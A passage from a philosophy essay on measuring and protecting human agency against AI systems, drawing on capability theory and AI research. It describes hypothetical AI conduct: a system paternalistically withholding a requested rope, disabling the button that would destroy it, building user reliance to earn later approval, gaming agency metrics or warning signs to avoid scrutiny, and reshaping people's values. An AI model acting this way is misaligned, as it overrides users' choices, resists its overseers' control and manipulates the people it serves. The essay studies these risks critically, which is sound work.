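which means that *q* must be below 1/64, or about 1.6%. Above that, it keeps the rope from her however well she understands the danger and however much she wants to climb. If she can buy a rope elsewhere, Claassen might not count this as interference with her liberty. If the system controls the supply, it is hard paternalism.

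Heitzig and Potham show that the system would also avoid offering people more choices than they can handle, because a long menu makes mistakes more likely. With their preferred setting, a woman who is nine times as likely to pick the pursuit she wants as any particular alternative would get a menu of exactly eight. The system would leave out a ninth even if it were perfectly safe.

They also expect the system to ask people to confirm some orders before it obeys them. Imagine that the woman wants one of two irreversible things done, and must give the same order *n* times in a row before the system acts. Each time, she has a probability ε of saying the wrong thing. Her capability *C* to get what she wants is then

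*C* = γⁿ [ (1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ − εⁿ) *C* ]

Here γ is the small discount for delay. The first term in the brackets is the chance that she gives the right order every time. The second covers cases where her answers disagree and she has to start again. Otherwise, with probability εⁿ, she gives the wrong order every time and loses what she wanted. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, solving for *C* gives 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks her to confirm once and 0.958 if it asks twice. The system therefore asks once and obeys if she confirms.

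This is mild soft paternalism, since the system is checking that the order is really hers. But Heitzig and Potham give a second reason for delay, which applies even to someone who never makes mistakes. An irreversible act ends her power to decide otherwise, so waiting preserves that power for longer. The system does obey eventually, because if it never carried out her orders, she would not have the capability to attain the goal at all.

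In another of their models, the system usually lets a person pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently take away the power its help gives her. She could not choose to do without the system for good, even if she accepted that she would manage less on her own.

Heitzig and Potham suspect that the system would teach people useful skills. But reducing people's dependence on it would take an extra rule, such as making the system assume that it might at some point start acting at random. Without such a rule, a system that assumed it would always be available would have less reason to keep the woman's Portuguese from fading, since it could translate for her.

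The system would deny her a climbing rope because she might fall. But if she asked it to remove her interest in all eight pursuits, it would help her, because losing interest does not lower her measured power. It might first ask her to confirm, in case she had misspoken.

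## Tracking exercised agency instead of particular functionings

A system that tracked how far the woman directs her own life would have a reason to refuse that request, because exercised agency depends on a person's own aims and she would be asking to lose all her old ones. A government that targeted exercised agency would look at what actually happens, as it would if it tracked functionings, but it would take no view on whether singing is better than chess. The recluse scores 0 for friendship but does very well on agency, because he spends his days on the solitude and mosses he wants.

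### Wellbeing and agency

This proposal draws on a distinction from Sen's 1984 Dewey Lectures, published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen 1985). Sen looks at people from two perspectives: wellbeing, which concerns how well a person's own life goes, and agency, which concerns whatever she values and tries to bring about, even if it may do her no good. He holds that neither perspective can subsume the other.

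The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who leaves a promising career to fight for global justice. The work pays no steady income and takes her to some of the most dangerous places. She is worse off but doing what she thinks most worth doing. For both well-being and agency, we can ask what a person is free to achieve or what she does achieve, which gives four combinations.

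| | Freedom | Achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | The good lives open to her | How good her own life actually is |
| Agency | Her power to bring about whatever she values | How much of what she values comes about |

Capability theorists mostly work in the top row, which has capabilities on the left and functionings on the right. An official who looked only at that row would think the campaigner had made a mistake.

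Exercised agency is only part of what the bottom right cell covers. If the campaigner wants a famine to end and other people end it, something she values has happened without her help. Sen later distinguished the success of a person's aims from the part she plays in that success.

The AI system didn't change either of the woman's freedoms, if freedom means what she could bring about if she wanted to. Her agency achievement is harder to assess. She used to have two aims, teaching and singing, and achieved both. The number of aims she achieves has since fallen from two to zero, but the share has gone from two out of two to zero out of zero, which is undefined. If her wish for a quiet day counts as an aim, she achieves one out of one, the same share as before. So a measure of agency detects the change only if it depends partly on how many aims she has or how much she cares about them.

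### Getting what one wants through other people

People who direct their own lives don't have to do everything themselves. In the same lectures, Sen contrasts direct control, which a person has when she carries out her choices herself, with effective power, which she has when things turn out as she would choose, whoever brings them about. Pettit reports Sen's example of an unconscious patient who would not have wanted a certain treatment. The doctors respect that preference, although they think going without the treatment lowers the patient's chances. Sen concludes that respecting it serves the patient's liberty, even though the patient cannot control anything. Effective power also helps answer Cohen's "athletic" charge.

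Pettit adds that a person's preference must be satisfied because it is her preference. This can happen when the people acting for her follow her instructions or fear that she will dismiss them. It can also happen through an arrangement that runs without her attention, so long as she would notice and change it if it stopped suiting her. Pettit calls this virtual control.

Like Begon, he also requires that her preference would decide the outcome whatever she preferred, without depending on anyone's favour. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison, and a servant could become free by learning to enjoy flattering his master.

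These conditions allow a good deal of willing delegation. A man whose AI assistant pays his bills and books his trains still directs his life if the assistant does these things his way and would stop when told. A nun who gets up when the bell rings and eats what the kitchen serves may also direct her life, if she could leave the order and would do so if it no longer suited her.

But the woman in the eight-option example also meets the conditions. She stays at home because she prefers to, and she would be back in the choir on Thursday if she preferred that. Pettit argues that a prisoner cannot gain freedom by adapting his preferences. By the same reasoning, the woman loses no freedom when a machine adapts hers. Effective power is a kind of freedom, so it misses this change, as the other conditional measures do. To notice the change, an official needs to know something about the aims she has.

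### Asking people why they do things

Development researchers have tried to measure agency by asking people about it. Sabina Alkire, an Oxford development economist who has worked on putting Sen's ideas into practice, argued that surveys too often used literacy or land ownership as stand-ins for agency. A woman can own land and have no say over it. Surveys also need to ask about separate parts of life, because she may run her farm as she likes but have no say at home.

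Alkire proposed a measure that psychologists had developed, the Relative Autonomy Index. It comes from self-determination theory, which sorts motives by how far people regard them as their own. For some activity, such as deciding what to plant, the interviewer asks how true three kinds of reason are:

- someone makes her do it, or she would be punished if she didn't (external)
- she wants to avoid blame or guilt (introjected, meaning that she has absorbed other people's demands without agreeing with them)
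- she thinks it is important herself (identified).

In a common version, she rates each from 1 (never true) to 4 (always true), and the score is

index = 3 × identified − 2 × external − 1 × introjected

Scores run from −9 to 9, and a positive score means that a person acts more from her own values than from pressure. The table applies the formula to invented answers. The last four people explain why they spend their days as they do.

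| Person | External | Introjected | Identified | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer who plants what her husband tells her to | 4 | 2 | 1 | −7 |
| The neighbour, who chose a quiet life | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The woman, if she now believes in a quiet life | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The woman, if she has no particular reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A carer with strong reasons of every kind | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

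In the farmer's case, the index does what Alkire wanted and picks up what a record of land ownership would miss. It also respects the neighbour. The last two rows show its best-known weakness. The weights add up to zero, so anyone who gives the same answer to all three questions scores 0, whether she has many reasons to act or none. Self-determination theorists call having no reason to act "amotivation", but this version of the index has no question about it. The weights are also a convention, and different ones could reverse the ranking of two people.

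Abstract questions about motives confuse some respondents, so later surveys describe characters who act for different reasons and ask how much the respondent resembles each one. People may also give the answer they think the interviewer wants. The biggest problem is that the index depends on what people say their values are. If the AI system had given the woman a sincere belief in idleness, she would get the highest possible score.

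### Looking for lost agency in conversations

A company that runs an AI assistant can look at what people do instead of asking them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation, whatever options she has. She is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead her to believe the forest is scrubland. It might press her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't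 express what she thinks.

Because people rarely state their values in a chat, the researchers mostly measured the potential for these distortions. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each distortion. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the model could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones.

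Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgments. In the cases of distorted action, users had often sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had written. Some regretted sending them at once and said things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant.

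The users' own ratings are evidence against relying on satisfaction. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which often included regret. Users can evidently tell when they have sent a message they regret, but those who have come to believe something false don't feel misled.

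Users choose whether to rate a conversation, so the sample may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts. When they picked the replies it scored highest, disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common. So the ratings show that approval is a poor way to detect disempowering replies, but not that training on human preferences must make assistants more disempowering.

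Sharma and colleagues rightly do not treat deference as a loss of agency in itself, since adults sometimes choose to defer. They also do not count every loss of skill as a loss of agency. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less able to act on her values.

By their definition, the woman in the eight-option example is disempowered if she still thinks that music matters but no longer does anything about it, because her actions don't fit her values. If the system removed those values too, her actions would no longer conflict with them. Her beliefs are accurate and she acts on the few wishes she has. The researchers acknowledge that people also need the ability to sense what matters to them, and say they could have made this a separate category but chose to look at its effects on value judgments. In any case, a study of single conversations would be unlikely to find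 her, because she has little to ask an assistant about.

### Scoring the assistant instead of the person

Testing an AI assistant is easier than observing its users over time. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as the capacity to shape one's future deliberately through action. They test assistants for six behaviors they think support it: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of people's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

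Language models wrote and checked 3,000 simulated requests, and another model scored the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses points for each fault, to a minimum of 0. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding a result without being told the answer. Deductions include 7 points for giving the answer away, 5 for a method that requires no thought from the student, and 4 for asking no guiding questions. An assistant that simply explained the result had 18 points of deductions and scored 0, while one that suggested an experiment and asked questions scored 10.

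Sturgeon and colleagues tested 25 models and found low to moderate support for agency. Models that did well on one of the six behaviors didn't reliably do well on the others. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst on avoiding value manipulation.

The value test is most relevant to the recluse. The simulated user has a very unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and must choose between it and something conventional, such as money. The assistant does well if it helps on the user's terms and badly if it steers the user towards the money. An assistant that passed would help the recluse with his mosses without repeatedly bringing up the pub. It would also help the woman stay at home, because the test rewards helping with whatever values a person arrives with, including any that another machine gave her the day before.

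Other parts of the benchmark can count willing delegation as a loss. Some simulated users ask the assistant to make an important decision for them, say they will act on its answer, and give reasons for wanting it to decide, such as stress. An assistant that does as they ask loses points. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that nobody should rely on current assistants for major decisions after a single exchange. That is sensible, but it is a judgement about the assistants, not about whether delegating reduces agency. They also concede that an experienced user may know her request is vague and still want an immediate attempt instead of a question. For such reasons, they describe the benchmark as a diagnostic tool and discourage treating it as a score to maximize.

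### How reliance builds up

Neither a single conversation nor a single test can show a habit forming. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models one mathematically. An AI system can only give advice, and the person is always free to ignore it. Let *e* be her reliance, the fraction of the time that she does what the advice says. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway. After each round, her reliance becomes

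*e*′ = (1 − *d*)*e* + *n*(1 − *e*)

where *n* is how strongly the system's messages build reliance and *d* is how quickly reliance fades. The first term is what remains of the old reliance. The second is the gain, which shrinks as less independence is left to lose.

Reliance stops changing when the gain equals the loss, so that *n*(1 − *e*) = *de*. Solving for *e* gives

*e* = *n*/(*n* + *d*)

Suppose *n* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.02. Reliance settles at 0.1/0.12, or about 0.83, wherever it starts. If it starts at zero, it passes half that level after six rounds. If the system then stopped building reliance, the existing reliance would take 35 rounds to fall by half.

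Oberman's example is a driver who starts by asking for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them. A year later, she still wants to go to the same places but couldn't find the way alone.

Oberman assumes that a system receives approval in each round and that people who rely on it more approve of it more. Under these assumptions, the system can have a reason to build reliance even if it has no aim of controlling anyone. A message that builds reliance is slightly less useful, so it lowers approval now but raises it later. Whether the later gains outweigh the loss can depend on how long the session lasts. In his worked example, the message lowers approval by 0.1 at once and raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The system discounts each round by 5% relative to the one before. If it opens with such a message, the later gains come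 to about 0.097 in a session of 15 rounds, which is less than the loss, and about 0.102 in a session of 16 rounds, which is more.

Oberman assumes that people approve of what they rely on, and that this link is steady. Sharma and colleagues' ratings fit that assumption but don't test it, because they only compare groups of conversations.

In this model, Oberman measures harm separately from reliance. He compares what the person could have secured by herself at the start, judged by her original goals, with what she can expect now, and he credits the advisor for actually helping. A driver with excellent directions may be better off even with a reliance of 0.83, but she has less to fall back on if the advice turns bad. In the example where a person chooses each round between a hard task she values and an easy one she doesn't, an advisor that always recommended the easy task would leave her doing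 the valued one only about one time in six.

Oberman finds that checking a system's influence once, before release, guarantees nothing about later harm, because the system's messages keep changing that influence. An outside limit on reliance does reduce the harm bad advice can do, and wiping the system's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice people have already taken.

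The model leaves out people who use advice to think, such as a driver who infers from an odd suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and picks her own route. It also keeps the person's goals fixed. Oberman says that a long relationship can also change what a person wants, but leaves this to future work. The woman in the eight-option example therefore falls outside the model. Her reliance could well be zero, since she takes nobody's advice.

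### Delegation, rest and busyness

Suppose an official combined these ideas and counted the things each person had decided on and was carrying through. The woman's count would drop from two to zero, so he would notice her. He would also notice her neighbour, the driver who had handed her route planning to a machine, a new father on leave who spent three months doing only what the baby required, and a man who had taken up meditation and was trying to want less.

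Using a share instead of a count would clear most of these people, since everything in the neighbour's day is there because she wants it, and the meditator is carrying out a demanding plan. But it would also clear the woman, because she wishes for a quiet day. So a count wrongly flags some people, and a share wrongly clears others. Weighting each aim by how much the person cares about it separates the two women only if the neighbour cares more about her quiet life than the woman does about hers. She may not, since many people retire without much passion for retirement.

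A high count can be just as misleading. A woman with three badly paid jobs and a sick parent makes dozens of decisions every morning and would gladly make fewer. Counting them as exercised agency gives her a high score because of demands that exhaust her.

An AI system that had to raise the count could easily do so without helping anyone. It could ask people to approve every item in their groceries. It could stop paying the bills of the man who had delegated them, so that he had to decide when to pay each one. It could let small things go wrong so that people had to sort them out. Clarifying questions support agency when the answers matter, but a system with a target would ask them even when they don't.

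The system might also install aims, as one that had to raise functionings might. If it gave the woman a strong wish to collect stamps, her count would rise, and so would her score on the Relative Autonomy Index. One could object that the aim isn't really hers, since the definition of exercised agency requires aims to be the person's own. Almost nothing else in the definition rules this case out, and none of the measures tests whether that requirement is met. The index relies on what people report, the benchmark takes the values they already have as given, and Oberman holds their goals fixed.

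Exercised agency does separate the two women, even without a theory of which aims are authentic, if we apply it to the change instead of to the life that followed. The neighbour chose to end her pursuits, while the woman's ended without her deciding it. An official who asked only how much each woman directs her life now would find no difference, but he would find a large one if he asked how much each had directed the end of her pursuits.

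### A warning sign or a target

Much of the trouble comes from trying to raise the measured level of agency. By what economists call Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. We could instead treat a fall in that level only as a reason to find out what has happened. Sharma and colleagues use four features of conversations in much this way: emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it, treating it as an authority, and being in a vulnerable state. They don't count any of these as disempowerment, but the more severe each one was, the more often conversations tended to show disempowerment, so they think the four are worth monitoring.

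Sen also uses an achievement, life expectancy, as a sign of the freedom he is interested in, the freedom to live long. In 1984, life expectancy was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka, although South Africa's national income per head was over six times Sri Lanka's. He argues that life expectancy indicates this freedom because nearly everyone who has the option of a longer life takes it. By the same reasoning, activity is a good sign of the ability to form aims only among people who would be active if they had that ability. Most people would be, but the neighbour and the meditator wouldn't.

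How much this matters depends on how others respond to the sign. Imagine a town of 10,000 people where, in one year, 200 give up most of their pursuits because they want a quieter life, and two do so because something has damaged their interest in everything. If the sign picked out all 202, only about 1% of them would have lost interest because of damage. If the government then sent them all for treatment, it would override 200 free decisions to reach two people. If a doctor or a friend called instead, 200 people would have a slightly unnecessary conversation. Even the calls have a drawback, since Carter would object to a state that inspected its citizens' motives whenever they slowed down, though this objection has less force against a friend.

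The comparison should also be with the person's own past. The recluse has lived quietly for years, so he would never set off an alarm, and the neighbour would set one off only once. But a slow change may never look like a drop. If the woman had given up one pursuit every few years while an assistant took over more of her days, each year would have looked much like the last.

A warning sign is still subject to Goodhart's law if the system being monitored can affect it. Suppose the AI system that maximizes the woman's happiness learns that people start asking questions when someone stops going out. It could keep her attending the choir every Thursday out of habit, with no interest in the music. Oberman's point about checks applies here, since the system would be affecting the sign that was supposed to expose it. Checking several signs, and consulting people who know her and don't depend on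 the system for their information, would make this harder.

When the friend does call, the woman and the neighbour both say they are fine. The friend could ask each of them how she came to stop, and whether there is anything she would still get up for.

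## Protecting practical reason and motivation as capabilities

One way to find out what the woman could come to care about is to ask her whether there is anything she would still get up for. Some philosophers think a just society should protect people's ability to form aims, as it protects health and the vote. If they are right, capability theorists can keep their rule of securing abilities and letting each person decide how to use them. They only need to include the ability to want things, which the AI system may have taken from her, in the list of protected abilities.

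### Nussbaum's internal capabilities

Nussbaum's list of capabilities already includes something close to it. *Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum 2011) defines practical reason as being able to form a conception of the good and to think critically about how to plan one's life. Practical reason organizes the other capabilities, since people use it to decide what to do with them. It is also part of another entry on the list, because Nussbaum writes that being able to work "as a human being" includes exercising practical reason.

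Nussbaum's entry on emotions, which includes being able to love, grieve and feel longing, is at least as relevant. The woman might still reason well about her life, and could perhaps give all the usual arguments for joining a choir, yet long for nothing. Her practical reason would then be more or less intact, and the loss would fall under emotions. Nussbaum lists longing as an ability, so her theory doesn't require anyone to long for anything.

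Nussbaum also divides capabilities into three kinds. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later development possible. Internal capabilities are developed traits and skills. Combined capabilities are internal ones together with circumstances in which a person can choose to use them. If a country teaches its citizens to argue about politics and then censors them, it has given them the internal capability but not the combined one. Opening politics to everyone gives neither capability to people who were left without schooling, although it does provide the circumstances that the combined one requires.

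Like the people without schooling, the woman has the external opportunity but lacks something internal. Whether she has lost a capability depends on whether motives can be internal capabilities. Nussbaum suggests that some can, since she counts emotional capacities and personality traits among them. Her example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose internal capabilities include political skill, sewing, new self-confidence and freedom from an earlier fear. Confidence affects what Vasanti will attempt as well as how well she does it. If confidence counts, the ability to take an interest in music presumably does too. A system that destroyed that ability would then have taken a combined capability from the woman, even though the choir has kept her place.

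A missing interest is not necessarily a missing capability. Someone who has never taken an interest in chess may still be able to develop one. Nussbaum doesn't say where an internal capability ends and a mere taste begins, but the ability to become interested is more plausibly an internal capability than the interest itself.

She also gives a reason to treat interference with a person's inner life as especially serious. Rape and simple robbery both damage a woman, but rape violates her dignity because it invades her thoughts and emotions and changes her relationship to herself. By similar reasoning, removing the woman's interest in singing would wrong her more deeply than closing the choir.

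Nussbaum extends equal entitlements to every child of human parents who is capable of at least some active striving, which excludes people in a permanent vegetative state. The woman in the example qualifies easily, but a more thorough procedure might leave someone awake, content and unable to strive for anything. It would be perverse if destroying more of a person's motivation weakened her claim to have it back. A defender of the theory could base the claim on what she was capable of before the procedure. Nussbaum also allows a surrogate to exercise some capabilities for people who can't, such as by voting on their behalf. A surrogate could ask for the procedure to be reversed, but couldn't care about singing for her.

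### Claassen's navigational agency

Claassen, who classified the exceptions to Nussbaum's rule, later built a theory of justice around a single ability of this kind. According to a review of his 2018 book *Capabilities in a Just Society* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he distinguishes two levels of agency. People have participational agency when they can act within a social practice, such as a religion, a trade or a family. They have navigational agency when they can also move between practices, leave one altogether or get a fair chance to reform it. A farmer's daughter who runs the farm well has participational agency. To have navigational agency, she must also be able to take up another occupation, such as nursing, or have a fair chance of changing how the family farms.

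Citizens are then entitled to the capabilities that navigational agency requires. Claassen sorts these into empowerment (such as education and civil liberties), subsistence (such as health, housing and food) and political participation. This requirement gives him a way to decide what belongs on the list. Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* points out that it isn't obvious where to stop once a theorist starts naming capabilities.

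If we think of the eight pursuits as practices, the woman can leave any of them but may no longer be able to join one, which would be a clear loss of navigational agency. An official who checked Claassen's three sets might miss this loss, because the woman still has her education, her rights, her house and her vote. Those are conditions for developing navigational agency, and they can all remain after it is lost, so the official would have to assess the agency itself.

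Other writers have put related conditions on opportunity. In 1989, Arneson argued that people should be equally able to "negotiate" their options. The health justice theorist Jennifer Prah Ruger includes motivation in her concept of health capability, and the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai writes about a capacity to aspire.

### Adding a set of possible aims

These proposals differ in detail but share a structure. Alongside *Q*, the set of lives open to a person, we can define a second set, *V*, of the aims she could come to adopt by her own reasoning. *V* is usually larger than the set of things she currently wants, but it excludes aims she could acquire only if someone installed them in her.

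Both sets matter, because she needs pursuits that are open to her and that she could come to care about. If *n* of the woman's eight pursuits meet both conditions and she has time for at most three, the number of lives she could both lead and come to want is

1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6

The 1 stands for the quiet life with none of them. When *n* is 8, the total is the familiar 93.

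| Person | Pursuits open to her | Pursuits she could come to want | Lives she could lead and come to want | Pursuits she follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman before the change | 8 | 8 | 93 | 2 |
| The woman afterwards, if she can no longer become interested | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The woman afterwards, if she could still regain her interest | 8 | 8 | 93 | 0 |
| Her neighbour | 8 | 8 | 93 | 0 |
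| A housebound woman who would love to do all eight | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

If the woman can no longer become interested, *V* distinguishes her from her neighbour, which neither *b* nor *Q* could do. We can also use *V* to see what a remedy should achieve. Restoring her ability to care about the eight pursuits would bring the number of lives back to 93, and she could keep sitting at home if she liked.

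The third row is less encouraging, because her figures are the same as her neighbour's if the system removed her interests but left her able to recover them by thinking things over. She still has every capability, even though the system changed what she wants without asking her. *V* measures lasting damage to the ability to form aims, but not the intrusion. To detect the intrusion, we would have to know how her wants changed.

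A larger *V* is also not always better. Someone who would take up any pursuit that a confident stranger recommended might have a very large one, unless we are strict about what counts as his own reasoning. And being unable to adopt some aims is no loss. Nussbaum says we wouldn't call a child mutilated because her upbringing had starved her capacity for cruelty, or because she had never learned to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head, an ability that is harmless but unimportant. An official who wanted to measure *V* by its contents would have to decide which aims are worth being able to adopt. He could avoid much of this by protecting the general ability to form and revise aims, and treating a sudden collapse of *V* as evidence of damage to that ability.

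### A proposal for AI systems

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, want AI systems to protect something like this ability directly. Much safety research tries to make a system do what people intend. Mitelut et al. object that a capable system can change people's intentions, and that this may be easier than solving hard problems for them.

People may not notice where their intentions come from. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain predicts the result of an action, and a person feels in control when the result matches the prediction. The two can match wherever the intention came from. The woman decides to stay at home and does so, and she would probably feel fully in charge of her day.

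Mitelut and colleagues define agency as a forward-looking ability to select goals that serve one's well-being, and note that this is broadly consistent with the capability approach. They also describe it as a capacity to seek out goals in the future. In their formula, a function *f* gives each available goal a value that reflects both its contribution to long-term well-being and the person's capacity to achieve it. Her agency is the sum

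*F* = Σ *f*(*g*)

over all her goals *g*. A plain sum has an obvious fault, since a big gain on one goal could outweigh the complete loss of another. They therefore multiply the new value of any goal that has lost value by a factor ζ. (This is not the exponent ζ in Heitzig and Potham's measure.)

Suppose the woman's eight goals are worth 1 each, so *F* is 8. A system halves the value of seven and raises the eighth, chess, to 6. The plain sum rises to 3.5 + 6 = 9.5. If ζ is 0.25, the seven damaged goals contribute 0.875 and the total is 6.875, below the original 8, so the change counts as a loss.

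But suppose the system removes the seven goals and raises chess to 9. The total is 9 both before and after the penalty, because multiplying seven zeros by 0.25 leaves them at zero, so the change looks like an improvement. The formula penalizes partial losses but not complete ones. Subtracting a fixed amount for each unit of value lost would fix this. If that amount were 1, the total would fall to 9 − 7 = 2.

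It is also unclear what *f* measures. If singing would be good for the woman whether or not she could care about it, its value may stay at 1 after the system has removed her interest, and we then learn no more from *F* than from *Q*. If its value depends on her being able to care, *F* comes closer to measuring *V*. Mitelut and colleagues don't settle this. They also count only goals that promote well-being, so somebody has to decide which goals do.

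### A simulation of shrinking aims

They use a small computer simulation to show how such a loss could happen. A simulated person chooses repeatedly among four actions with the same average reward. The safest gives 1 every time, and the riskiest gives 100 once in a hundred tries. An AI system estimates from the results which action is best. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, its estimates favored the four actions 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, purely by chance.

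In the next version, the value of each action to the person drifts at random, as tastes might under the influence of friends and fashions. The person keeps choosing all four actions about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI system that recommends the action it estimates the person values most and slightly raises that action's value to the person. Although each nudge is only 1/200 as strong as the random influence, the person comes to choose one action almost exclusively.

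Such weak nudges can matter because they tend to favor the same action, while random pushes mostly cancel out. If all the random pushes were the same size, 10,000 of them would typically produce a net movement of about 100 pushes, and 10,000 nudges in one direction would add up to the equivalent of 50. The system also reinforces its own advice, because it goes on to recommend the action it has promoted.

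The person can still choose the other three actions. In the terms used above, *Q* stays the same and something like *V* shrinks. But the simulation is built on the assumption that advice changes what people value, so we can't learn from it how strongly real advice does so, or whether a real person would grow bored and rebel.

Giving the system a fixed record of the person's original values reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the system could shift the value of any action worked much better. Mitelut and colleagues call this result trivial, and in a sense it is, because the limit directly forbids the shifts that caused the loss. The result is still useful for capability theorists, because the limit doesn't require judging which of the four actions is best, and it applies only to the AI system, so the person's tastes can still change for other reasons. But the limit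 would also block some welcome influence, such as a system gradually bringing someone to love chess.

### Whether forming aims needs a motive of its own

Adding *V* may only move the problem, because a person can keep the capacity to form aims but lose the motive to use it, just as she can keep every option but lose the motive to use any. Suppose the woman reasons as well as ever and would take up singing if she thought seriously about her life, but she never wants to think about it. If *V* contains whatever she would adopt on reflection, it still contains all eight pursuits. We could also protect her motive to reflect, but she might then need another motive to exercise that one, and so on without end.

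*Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?* (Brune 2018) usefully distinguishes active capacities, such as skills and know-how, from passive ones, such as traits and dispositions. People generally decide to use a skill, but many dispositions operate without any decision, as when someone hears a smoke alarm. In the same way, people seldom decide to start reconsidering their lives. They find themselves doing it when, for example, a friend dies or a grandchild asks why they gave up the piano.

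The regress can stop there if we define *V* by what a person would come to adopt as she encountered reasons in ordinary life. The woman who never reflects then has a small *V*, however well she would reason if she did. We must also specify how much prompting is ordinary, since some patients with basal ganglia damage act when someone instructs them but do almost nothing otherwise.

Stopping the regress in this way makes the capacity include a responsiveness that must actually operate, and something that actually operates in a person is a functioning. A government that protects this capacity is therefore no longer protecting only an opportunity. But the functioning is undemanding, and it leaves the woman free to ignore every pursuit that occurs to her. Nussbaum says that functionings need not be especially active, and gives lying peacefully in the grass as an example.

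### Whether the proposal favors people who plan

The definition of *V* refers to a person's own reasoning, but not everyone lives by their own reasoning. A woman may follow her church's teaching because it is her church's teaching, and be happy. A theory that protects the power to form and revise aims seems to be modeled on a different kind of person, perhaps someone who regularly reviews their goals.

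Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, raises a similar objection to Sen, who refuses to draw up a fixed list of capabilities and wants people to work out what they have reason to value through public debate and personal reflection. Jansson replies that Sen has already decided, without any debate, that such reflection is valuable. Making it the proper method also rules out others, such as relying on tradition, authority or religion. In one of Sen's examples, a woman rejects education in a society that bans it for women. Sen suspects that she has adapted her preferences to what she cannot have. Jansson asks how we would know that this isn't her genuine preference.

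Part of the answer is that *V* contains what a person could come to adopt, so she never has to review her life. The churchgoer passes if she would start to question her elders when they gave her a strong enough reason, such as telling her to turn away her son. Nussbaum adds that practical reason entails protection for liberty of conscience and religious observance, so it protects believers too.

This doesn't help someone whose upbringing has left her unable to question anything. Claassen argues that rational people who merely participate in practices must, on reflection, come to see themselves as able to navigate between them, and so must claim a right to do so. The Notre Dame reviewer doubts that they must, and thinks it better to defend navigational agency as an attractive ideal, whether or not the argument for its necessity works. The argument also starts from reflection, which someone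 with this upbringing doesn't engage in.

*An Agency-based Capability Theory of Justice* presents Claassen's theory as "substantive but non-perfectionist", but in his later book he accepts a moderate perfectionism. The later description seems more accurate, because a state that makes sure every child learns about other ways of life relies on the view that it is good to be able to choose among them, and some parents reject that view.

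Protecting adults from an AI system requires a weaker premise. The churchgoer can object to a machine that removes her faith while she sleeps without admiring people who plan their lives. She and the man with the five-year plan could agree on a rule against such a machine, each for their own reasons, which is the kind of consensus Nussbaum looks for. The perfectionist objection is therefore strong against cultivating *V* in everyone but fairly weak against preventing others from destroying it.

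### Capacities that depend on use

Brune doubts that a theory can secure internal capabilities without also promoting functionings. Part of his argument is that an official who has to allocate help can't tell how far a person has developed an ability unless that person uses it. Nussbaum similarly infers from Gujarat's high rate of political participation that its people have political capabilities, though she adds that a person might be fully capable of voting and choose not to.

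This is a bigger problem for *V* than for voting. *V* gives a good account of the difference between the woman and her neighbour, but an official could not easily use it to detect that difference, because neither of them is doing much that he could observe. He might learn something from how each responds to new invitations. Over a few years the neighbour might accept one, but she might also decline them all.

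Brune also argues that people learn to read, swim, make music and keep up friendships by doing these things, in adulthood as well as childhood. Adults who could once read and write often lose the skill after a long time without practice. Nussbaum grants that people typically acquire an internal capability through some kind of functioning and may lose it if they have no chance to function. Brune concludes that theorists who emphasize the internal side of capabilities will always have to promote functionings, and so can hardly avoid being accused of paternalism, whether or not the accusation is justified.

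If forming aims is an ability like these, a government can't protect *V* unless people go on forming aims. How much this would require depends on how general the ability is. In the earlier example, compulsory practice of all eight pursuits took eight of the woman's nine places over three seasons. If following any one pursuit preserved her ability to care about new things, one place would be enough, and she could choose the pursuit. Ordinary decisions about meals and walks might even be enough. But an interest in chess may not preserve the ability to care about music, in which case she would again need eight places.

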